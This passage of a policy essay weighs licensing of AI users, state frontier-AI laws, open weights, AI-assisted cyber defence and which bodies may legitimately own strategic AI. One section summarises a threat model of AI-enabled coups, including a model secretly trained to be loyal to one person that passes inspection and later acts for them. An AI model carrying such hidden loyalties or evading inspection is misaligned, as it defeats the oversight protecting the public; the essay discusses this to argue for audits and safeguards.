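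Smith asks why society does not treat such agents like guns. He offers cars as a counterexample, because people can drive them into crowds but the economy cannot do without them. Restricting agents would sacrifice similar benefits.

He does not propose a licensing scheme, and his counterexample is a poor argument for leaving agents unregulated. American drivers must pass a test, register their cars and, in nearly every state, carry insurance. Federal law requires none of this of someone buying an ordinary rifle. A government can therefore regulate a dangerous machine closely and still let most adults use it.

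### What a licence can check

A licensing system can check the person who wants a dangerous item, where they keep it, the item itself, or what they do with it. American rules combine these checks in different ways.

A licensed gun dealer must check whether the buyer belongs to a prohibited group, such as people convicted of serious crimes. The check does not cover the buyer's skill or intended use of the gun, and federal law does not require it for most sales between private individuals. It also relies on the buyer's past, and many mass shooters have bought their guns legally because they had not yet done anything to disqualify them.

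Driver licensing tests skill, and the rules apply mainly on public roads. Insurance ensures that victims of ordinary accidents can get some compensation, and makes risky drivers pay more. Insurance would work less well for AI disasters, because no teenager could afford a policy that would cover the damage from an epidemic.

Explosives rules regulate where the material is kept as well as who handles it. Businesses that use commercial explosives need a federal licence or permit, and officials screen the employees who handle them. The business must store the explosives in an approved magazine, keep records, and report a theft within 24 hours of discovering it.

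The rules for dangerous pathogens are the strictest. A laboratory that holds any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government and accept inspections. The FBI screens everyone with access. The laboratory also needs approval to transfer a sample or carry out certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to the drugs used against it.

Here is how each system might work for a hosted model and for downloaded weights.

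| Existing system | What it checks | Equivalent for a hosted model | Equivalent for downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm background check | The buyer | Check each customer's identity and record before giving access | Check the person downloading, though anyone they pass a copy to escapes the check |
| Driver licensing and insurance | The driver, the vehicle and use on public roads | Require training and insurance for customers whose agents act on other people's systems | Put the same duties on businesses; private use would be hard to see |
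| Explosives permit | The holder, the staff and the storage site | Vet an organization and its staff, secure their accounts and keep logs | License the data centres that can run the largest models |
| Pathogen rules | The staff, the laboratory, the listed agent and some experiments | Approve named people and projects for listed capabilities | Approve each site that receives a copy, which works only if the developer never publishes the weights |

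A hosted model could fit any of these systems because every request passes through the operator's computers. The operator can check a customer once, as a gun dealer can, but unlike the dealer it can also watch what the customer does and withdraw access later.

Licensing every user of every agent would still be excessive, since most people use agents to write code or answer email. A narrower approach would follow the pathogen rules, which exempt most of microbiology by covering only a list of organisms. An AI version would cover a list of capabilities.

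### Developers that vet their own users

Developers have already built something like this for cybersecurity, including OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Ordinary customers get models with standard safeguards that block some security work. Adults who pass a review can join Daybreak Blue, where some models refuse fewer requests. Daybreak Red, for approved organizations, permits advanced work such as authorized attacks on a client's network. A purchase does not guarantee approval. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access.

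Access to the strongest model in the programme requires further approval. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and gave it a cybersecurity rating of "Critical", up from "High" for its predecessor. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped researchers develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown.

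Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. Individuals can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID, and the company aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organizations whose staff attack systems with permission. These organizations must attest to background checks and organization-controlled devices, supply evidence of their expertise, and limit access to 75 people. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and is limited to 25 people. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

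These checks go well beyond a firearm background check, and the top tier is fairly close to the pathogen rules. But no law requires them, and they cover cybersecurity rather than the engineered virus in Smith's example. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days but has no outside appeal, whereas someone denied a federal explosives licence can demand a hearing and then go to court. The lack of an appeal will matter more if vetted access becomes necessary for defending a hospital or a bank.

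The government briefly had a larger role in June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners that the Trump administration had approved. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The model is now generally available, but during the weeks it was restricted, officials were in effect licensing users without a statute that defined who qualified.

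Vetting users for special access also depends on the safeguards in the ordinary version. Smith's teenager tricks that version into helping him, much as a thief can steal explosives without a permit. Licensing users is therefore only as effective as the safeguards that make the unlicensed version refuse. The export order against Anthropic followed a reported weakness in such safeguards.

### State laws that regulate developers

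California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, none of which requires users to have a license. The laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template". Their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes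 the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so developers have to consider Smith's scenario.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. But developers must disclose an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

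Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it adds annual independent audits, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says this requirement does not begin until 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its framework, which a regulator would struggle to do by reading published documents.

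The three AI laws most closely resemble the safety rules for car manufacturers, which govern how a company designs and sells cars. A separate system licenses drivers, but the AI laws have no equivalent for users. Under any of them, the teenager can open an account without passing a test, explaining his plans or showing that he has no criminal record.

The laws could still make some private vetting binding. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If OpenAI's framework promised that only vetted customers would get its most dangerous cyber models, giving them to everyone could be a violation. But the developer chooses whether to make such a promise, and it can later revise the framework if it publishes its reasons.

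### Weights that anyone can download

User licensing stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer monitor users or cut them off. A website could check people before they download the model, but anyone who passed could post a copy elsewhere.

Congress could make unlicensed possession a crime, as it has done with unregistered machine guns. Most companies would comply, and prosecutors could bring an additional charge after an attack. But officials could not find hidden copies without searching private computers, and the law would have little effect on users abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a similar lesson from the encryption controls of the 1990s, which failed partly because people could copy and share the software at almost no cost.

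The size of the largest models offers some temporary protection. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, roughly the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Few people own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it. As with explosives, a government could require sellers to identify their customers, in this case data centre operators renting out enough chips to run a very large model. This rule would miss foreign data centres and smaller models, which keep improving, and operators may know how many chips a customer rents without knowing what the customer is running.

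A check is reliable only before a model's weights are published. A regulator could require developers to test models for listed capabilities and withhold the weights of any models that have them. This would license the developer to release a model, but it would achieve little unless other countries adopted the same rule, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. None of the three state laws forbids developers from publishing weights.

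Other controls would keep working. In Smith's story, the teenager still needs a laboratory to make the virus. The pathogen rules apply to the laboratory whether the design came from Claude, an open model or a textbook, and many companies that make DNA to order already screen their customers. A list of known pathogens might not include a newly designed one, so both the rules and the screening would need to cover genetic sequences by what they do as well as by name. For biology, improving these controls is probably a better use of effort than trying to license people who already have the weights.

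### Whether wide access helps defenders

Thompson would reject most of this. In Stratechery he argues that a world with only closed models would give their owners "unimaginable power". He adds that a few responsible stewards could not keep AI safe, because so many others have a reason to build their own models. He concludes that since AI will spread, the best defence against it will be AI, and that open models are "ultimately safer".

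The argument is plausible for software. A defender who finds a flaw can remove it for good, and one patch can protect millions of machines. Defenders can also examine their own code before releasing it, which outsiders often cannot do. If Thompson is right that attackers will get capable models despite restrictions, the restrictions mainly burden defenders who obey them.

One reply is that attackers may benefit before defenders do. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to confirm it, write and distribute a patch, and get people to install it. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 so that selected organizations could use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software.

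The results look poor at first. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By early November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings in open-source software, which is free for anyone to use and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 of them, or about 0.6 per cent, as fixed. Since September the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

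That percentage is too harsh, because most of the findings were unreviewed candidates that nobody had sent to the maintainers. Anthropic counts 5,087 reported flaws and says maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12 per cent. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that the higher patch count includes every fix a maintainer released, whether or not they answered the report. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. But even on Anthropic's count, maintainers had not yet patched most of the reported flaws.

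There are too few people who can check reports of software flaws and write fixes. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and it has sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Giving the same models to millions more people would leave existing maintainers with more reports to check.

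Organizations with enough staff have done much better. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches. Cornelißen's own small project checked each finding before reporting it, and by its own count maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120.

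A patch protects nobody until people install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to have used. Microsoft's figures, in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, range from about two weeks for Windows workstations to more than a year for some network equipment. Attackers are faster, and Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that they first used serious flaws an average of three days after publication, based on 43 flaws that they began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026.

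So far, the surge in discoveries has not caused a matching surge in attacks. Only 8 per cent of the threat reports in the same study mention AI as a working part of an attack, and Microsoft finds that attackers have used only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999. This weakens the case for an emergency ban on public access, but it is less reassuring about the future, since restricted access may be one reason attackers have not used the best models more.

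The timing evidence favours giving defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues that trusted defenders should have frontier models before attackers use such tools at scale. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That is longer than the 87-day median for installing a patch but much too short for the network equipment that is slowest to patch, and defenders lose part of that time waiting for someone to write the patch. Thompson's word "ultimately" leaves room for such a head start.

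Vetting could leave out the defenders who most need help. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that poorly funded organizations with old computer systems face stronger attackers but cannot use AI defences. Open models would lower the price of those defences, but a small hospital would still need someone to install patches. Public money to pay maintainers and replace old equipment might protect the hospital more than open access or a licence would.

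Thompson's argument is much weaker for biology. A software company can send a patch to every customer within hours, but Britain's first mass vaccinations in 2020 came about 11 months after the coronavirus's genome was published, and that was exceptionally fast. If a model could help a novice make a contagious virus, giving the same model to everyone would not make vaccines arrive in time. Smith's case for restricting access is therefore strongest for biological capabilities. However, he thinks it will take an attack to change people's minds, and developers would have to withhold the weights before one happened.

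## Who may legitimately own strategic AI capabilities

A developer that withholds a dangerous model's weights from the public still has them. Thompson and Smith think that a private company should not have the final say over a sufficiently powerful model. But even if one holder is unsuitable, it does not follow that another would be better.

### Legitimacy, legality and power

Weber called power legitimate when people accept it as rightful. Political philosophers more often mean that the holder has a moral right to it, whatever people believe, and that is the sense needed here.

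Legitimacy differs from both power and legality. During the Second World War, German occupiers controlled Norway, but the Norwegian government in London still had the right to govern it. South Africa's apartheid governments took office legally, under election laws that denied most of the population a vote. Anthropic legally owns Claude, but that does not settle whether any company should own a far more dangerous model. Thompson's claim in Stratechery that "might still makes right" leaves little room for these distinctions.

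The more an owner can do to people who never agreed to deal with it, the more justification it needs. A company needs little justification to own a spelling checker, for example. Four criteria are useful for judging who may own a strategic AI capability, meaning one large enough to change what a state can do to others.

- **Accountability:** The people whom the holder could harm should have some way to make it answer for its conduct.
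- **Limits on abuse:** Somebody outside the holder's control should be able to stop a particular misuse, even when the holder is popular.
- **Competence:** The holder has to prevent theft and accidents, because a well-meaning owner who loses the weights has armed the thief.
- **Removal:** Others should be able to take the capability away from a bad holder without its consent.

No candidate does well on all four, so each has to be compared with realistic alternatives. In 2006, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a similar standard for international institutions, arguing that an institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better.

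| Holder | Whom it answers to | What limits abuse | Competence | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Shareholders, customers and regulators | Law, competitors and staff who can leave | Strong technical skill, but pressure to hurry | Its board or controlling shareholder, or the state |
| Elected government | Voters | Courts, the legislature and officials who can refuse | Long experience with secrets, but a mixed record on computer security | Voters |
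| Authoritarian government | Its own ruling group | Mainly other states | Varies | Usually nobody, without a revolt |
| Several states jointly | Member governments | Members that watch one another | More sites and staff to protect | Members, if the voting rules allow it |
| Everyone, through open weights | Nobody in particular | Criminal law, mostly after the harm | Nobody can secure every copy | Nobody |
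| Nobody, under a ban | Not applicable | Inspectors | Depends on detecting secret projects | Not applicable |

### Private firms

Unelected executives at AI companies make rules that affect millions of people. An essay in Compact argues that engineers act as regulators when they set a model's limits, because they build in ideas of right and wrong use. Customers who dislike the rules can switch to another model, but people whom an army identifies as targets with a model's help cannot.

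In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that a democratic state has a legitimacy that a company, as currently understood, cannot have, because a state exists to serve all its people while a company exists mainly to sell products and reward investors. Wroe accepts that private ownership works for most products. But he worries that AI's skill at coding could let one developer turn a small lead into a permanent one, and he thinks even a handful of dominant firms would have too much power.

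Some developers have tried to make themselves more trustworthy through their charters. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would gain the power to elect most of its board. The trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no vote. Anthropic also said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

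OpenAI's charter was tested in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Altman. The board had a duty to serve humanity rather than investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board. They had the legal right to remove him but could not make the decision last. Meta's board could not even try to remove Mark Zuckerberg against his wishes, because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

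The stronger limits on AI companies are external. A developer cannot tax or imprison anyone, its competitors can serve customers it turns away, and a court can order it to stop. These limits require several capable firms and a government strong enough to enforce the law against them. If Smith is right that superintelligence will eventually make the companies stronger than the government, even a well-written charter would be a poor substitute for these limits.

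### Ball's defence of property

Dean Ball, the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the government's treatment of Anthropic was more dangerous than the company's restrictions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he made his case against the Pentagon in March, while he worked at a think tank, and has since joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to build a policy team.

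In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Ball again conceded that the government had a point about private companies setting public policy. If the two protections mattered so much, he said, the company should have refused in 2024 to sell anything to the military until Congress wrote them into law.

Ball objected to the punishment. As he understood it, the government was telling companies to accept whatever terms it set or it would try to destroy them. He called this a usurpation of private property. He also questioned how normal the Pentagon's demand was, since a contract for a missile does not grant permission for "all lawful use", and commercial software often comes with restrictions.

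On this view, property rights protect people from arbitrary power as well as rewarding owners. If officials can ruin one company for refusing a contract, every other company has a reason to please them, and the next administration can use the same power. Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?* suggests that Musk and Karp could eventually be among the losers. A reader of Noahpinion warned that a Democratic administration could declare SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril supply chain risks.

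Smith answers that the dispute is about the monopoly on force, not about law, norms or private property. The best version of this reply is that property rights depend on a state that can enforce them. If a company could defeat the state, it would not need the state to protect its property, and nobody else could rely on the state to protect theirs from the company.

That reply would work against a company that had such power, but Anthropic does not. Ball's point about arbitrary power would also hold if Smith's forecast came true, because a government with good reason to control frontier AI could still do so through laws that apply to every developer. Such laws can include a way to remove a bad holder, as bank regulation does. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators closed it on a Friday and had put a new chief executive in charge of its successor by the following week.

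### Wiblin's answers to three charges

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, has long called for more government oversight of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen accused people like him of hypocrisy for opposing government control of AI after having wanted it. Wiblin (2026) replies that people can support some kinds of government control and oppose others. For example, someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

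This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but not the practical problem that anyone who asks for a powerful regulator has to expect people they distrust to run it sometimes. Wiblin partly accepts this when he says that the best process can produce a bad outcome and that people may weigh process against outcome. It is safer to design each of the regulator's powers on the assumption that an opponent will eventually use it.

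Another charge was naivety, on the grounds that a government will crush any company that tries to set conditions on such a powerful technology. Wiblin accuses Thompson of turning a forecast into a moral claim. He also doubts that fear of a private superpower explains the Pentagon's conduct, because a government with that fear would have dealt with the whole industry, guarded against leaks to China and asked Congress for legislation.

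Thompson's best reply is that he was describing how states behave, and TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) presents his argument that way. A description can be accurate even if Hegseth had other motives. But nine months after Thompson's essay, Anthropic was neither subservient nor destroyed, and Amodei still ran it. Thompson can say he meant that subservience and destruction would be the only outcomes once AI rivals the US military. If so, the events of 2026 do not yet test his argument.

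The remaining charge, which Luckey made most forcefully, was that Anthropic's position was undemocratic. Wiblin denies that democracy obliges people to supply whatever the government wants. He also cites a poll by YouGov and The Economist in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits on a less scrupulous successor.

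The poll supports passing a law more than it supports letting a company choose the restrictions. Luckey can also repeat that somebody has to interpret the restrictions, and that voters cannot dismiss a company's lawyers. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh says that as defence secretary he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms. He imagines Musk reserving the right to cancel a Starlink contract if Musk decided that a Democratic administration was fighting an unauthorized war. Wiblin accepts that such worries could justify ending a contract. Wiblin and Luckey therefore disagree mainly about what the government may do to a supplier after ending the contract.

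### One elected government

Thompson would prefer that the US government, rather than Amodei, wield the "unimaginable power" of closed AI systems. Smith warns in Noahpinion that if Amodei personally commanded the only organization with a superintelligence, he would be "the Emperor of Earth". The same would be true of a president who personally commanded such an organization.

Elections give a democratic government its best claim to hold a strategic AI capability, because they let voters remove the government. But voters can remove a leader only if soldiers, officials and judges enforce the result. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and legislators got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office.

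People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, which makes power harder to seize. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection, because a leader may need very few people if AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey one person. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model might pass inspection, enter military systems and later act for that person. A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan a takeover, hack its opponents or design weapons. A company's leaders could use the last two methods, so the argument applies to private owners too.

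This is a forecast, since no current AI system can replace an army. AI surveillance is closer to happening. Ball told the Hoover Institution that AI could in effect give the intelligence agencies tens of millions of analysts. Human analysts can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, but software does so only if somebody has trained it to.

For this reason, the trained refusals that worried the D.C. Circuit can also be a safeguard. A model can refuse to help arrest opposition legislators, as a conscientious soldier would, but it can also refuse a lawful order to intercept a missile, which is the failure that Judge Katsas feared. Letting a company alone decide which orders its model refuses gives it some of the power that Luckey objects to, but refusals chosen by the president alone offer no protection from the president.

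Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend setting rules against AI that is loyal to one official, auditing AI for hidden loyalties, and giving several separate groups access to the strongest systems. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive branch get approval from Congress before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Such rules matter more than which agency owns the model. A government that owned a model but shared control of it among its branches could be safer than one that had exclusive use of a contractor's model.

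### Congress as the rule-maker

Rozenshtein (2026) took a middle position in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, a week before the Pentagon's deadline expired. He accepts that a company may choose its customers and terms. But he also thinks the military must decide how to use its tools, since nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell it a fighter jet and then choose the missions. He proposes that the company may refuse to sell and the government may buy elsewhere, but neither may compel the other.

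Rozenshtein warns readers who dislike the Trump administration that siding with Anthropic is easy for them. A president elected in 2028 might find that xAI, whose model Grok the Pentagon has put on classified networks, refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Rozenshtein thinks that president should be free to drop the company.

His practical argument for legislation is that Anthropic's refusal could not restrain the government for long, because officials can get an unrestricted model from another company. Only a law would still apply after a change of supplier or president. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, what sellers must or must not build into them, and what the public must be told about their use. A column in Lawfare observes that Michael's own complaint about a company making policy beyond what Congress had passed also supports legislation.

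Congress is the obvious weakness. Ball wrote in his essay on the dispute that people serious about an outcome no longer treat passing a law as their first plan. Members have still proposed safeguards, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines. A statute would also be hard to enforce inside classified systems, where outsiders rarely see what happens.

Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) rejects "private sovereignty" over national security and instead proposes a negotiated partnership in which companies innovate and governments decide on defence. Its suggested contract terms include audits, incident reports and limits on scope. The proposal leaves open the hardest question, which is how to set the limits on scope that Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on.

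Rozenshtein's position covers how AI is used but not who owns it. That is enough for the 2026 dispute, in which the company could not overpower anyone. Rules for a developer strong enough to ignore Congress would need to cover what it may build and take effect earlier.

### Authoritarian states

Smith's argument applies to dictatorships as well as democracies. He writes that no nation-state, "a republic, a democracy, or otherwise", can reasonably be expected to let private warlords emerge. If the need for a monopoly on force gives the American government a right to frontier AI, it gives the Chinese Communist Party the same right.

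This is consistent as a prediction, because China is no more likely than the United States to accept a rival. Existing law also treats the two alike, recognizing both among the five nuclear-weapon states without requiring that they be democracies.

It fails as a claim about legitimacy because citizens of an authoritarian state cannot hold their rulers accountable or vote them out. They depend even more than voters do on the willingness of soldiers and officials to disobey. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the regime collapsed within weeks. A ruler with obedient machines would not need to worry that security forces might hold back.

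Thompson and Luckey avoid this problem by appealing to elected leaders, but they then have to add democracy as a premise. Their claim that only states may own strategic AI capabilities becomes the claim that only accountable states may, and the American government has to meet that standard too.

The remaining argument for letting an authoritarian state hold a decisive AI capability is that it would maintain a balance of power. If the United States alone had such a capability, no other country could restrain it, and a Chinese equivalent would limit what an American president could do abroad. A Chinese capability would give other governments a reason to negotiate with Beijing, as they do over nuclear weapons, but it would not give Chinese citizens any control over their rulers.

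### States without a frontier developer

Most people in the world cannot vote for the American president or Anthropic's directors, and the June export order showed how much both can affect them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* asks why anyone abroad would let a single American company or government control their relationship to the most powerful technology.

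GPS offers a precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Its European allies responded by building Galileo, their own satellite navigation system. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI would be even less credible than those about GPS, because private firms own the models and have obligations to shareholders as well as to their government.

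Access can also become a bargaining tool. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a huge AI campus. Ball sees a drawback for the United States in such politics. When he worked in government, he told foreign officials to think of themselves as dealing with Microsoft, which is more stable than an administration that changes every four years. That assurance is less convincing if Washington treats its companies as instruments of the state.

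Few countries could build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in an index they cite have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Smaller forms of independence are affordable. A government could spend tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars to run open-weight or licensed models on computers it controls, and less than $10 million to adapt a model to a national language. Running models on its own computers would protect it from a sudden cut-off but give it no say over what the leading developers build.

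Frazier (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that every country seeking complete control of its own chips, data, energy and talent would be harmful. In his view, governments would justify the expense on military grounds and neglect uses such as health care. He proposes access agreements that make sharing the default, so that a country would have to justify withholding a technology. He also suggests that governments put a share of their military AI budgets, such as 5 per cent, into independent funds for public uses.

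Such an agreement would have required the United States to give its allies reasons for the June order. It is less clear why a leading state would accept that obligation, although American developers' growing foreign revenue gives the United States some incentive.

These states' claims vary in strength. Their people have a strong claim to protection from attacks and accidents, and a good claim to notice before a government cuts off a service that their hospitals use. Their claim to part ownership is weaker, because most of them did not pay for the models. But Sanders argues that the public wrote the training material, and if that entitles Americans to a share of the profits, it also entitles Kenyans and Brazilians to one.

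### Joint ownership by several states

In June 1946 the United States proposed joint ownership of the technology behind nuclear weapons. The plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, called for an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

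The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and refused to give up the veto. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The plan had asked the Soviet Union to accept inspection while the United States kept its advantage, and an AI agreement would face the same problem over who gives up what first.

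The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman and Hassabis have cited as a model, inspects facilities but leaves their ownership to states or companies. Hassabis has also suggested a joint research project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote on the governing council. MAGIC, a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, would go further and give one international consortium the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI.

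CERN is an awkward model for a dangerous capability, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A closer precedent is Urenco, which enriches uranium under a 1970 treaty between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Governments can share a sensitive technology, since this arrangement has lasted for more than half a century. But each additional partner adds places from which the technology can be stolen. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs that helped Pakistan build its bomb.

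Joint ownership would do most to limit abuse, since no single president could turn the capability against the other members. Accountability would be weaker, because voters would have to act through their own government, whose delegate would have one vote among many. An exclusive consortium would also have no competitor, so if a faction captured it, no outside power might be able to take the capability back. This is a reason to prefer joint inspection of several developers to a single joint laboratory.

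### Everyone or nobody

Open weights do the most to prevent a monopoly, because no company or government can withdraw a copy that somebody already has. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint statement from July 2026 in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. The argument is sound, although several of the signatories profit when people run open models. The drawback of open weights is that nobody can take a model away from someone who misuses it, or recall a dangerous capability. Equal access to the weights also does not mean equal power, since a state with large data centres can run thousands of copies for every one that a citizen runs.

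A ban would prevent anyone from holding the capability. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organized a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Sanders's proposed ban has a similar target. If nobody knows how to control such a system, every candidate owner fails the test of competence, and it matters little which of them is accountable.

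A ban on superintelligence would have a precedent in the treaty on biological weapons. Most countries have obeyed that treaty, but the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. To catch such violations, a ban on superintelligence would need inspectors with access to data centres and governments willing to act on what they found. Those powers would be considerable, though less dangerous than superintelligence itself. The ban would also deprive people of medicines or wealth that superintelligence might have produced. Today's frontier models would stay with their owners, so the dispute about who controls them would continue.

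### Handing decisions to AI

People could also hand some decisions to AI. In his Hoover Institution interview, Ball imagined a system smarter than everyone in the Department of War that decided for itself what counted as domestic mass surveillance. He called this a caricature, but thought many people had not yet seriously considered machines making real decisions.

According to Ball, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon relies on technical safeguards that could work similarly. A model could check whether each request amounts to domestic mass surveillance and refuse if it does. Congress, the courts and the Pentagon have not agreed on what that phrase covers, so the model would apply a contested rule that no legislature had written.

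His interviewer, the economist Russ Roberts, argued that choices between competing values have no correct answer for a more intelligent system to find. Roberts worried less that AI would choose wrongly than that people would treat its choice as settled. Ball was not convinced that such choices were beyond AI, and said he would prefer Claude's answer to Hegseth's on a moral question about nine times out of ten. But he thought automating politics was probably a "category error", because politics depends on relationships between people.

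Even an AI with excellent judgement would do badly on accountability and removal. If its developer could still retrain it, the developer would have the final say, and the objections to private power would still apply. If nobody could retrain it or switch it off, people would have no remedy when it made a mistake. A legislature could still delegate particular decisions to AI, as legislatures delegate interest rates to central banks, provided it could overrule those decisions and take the power back.
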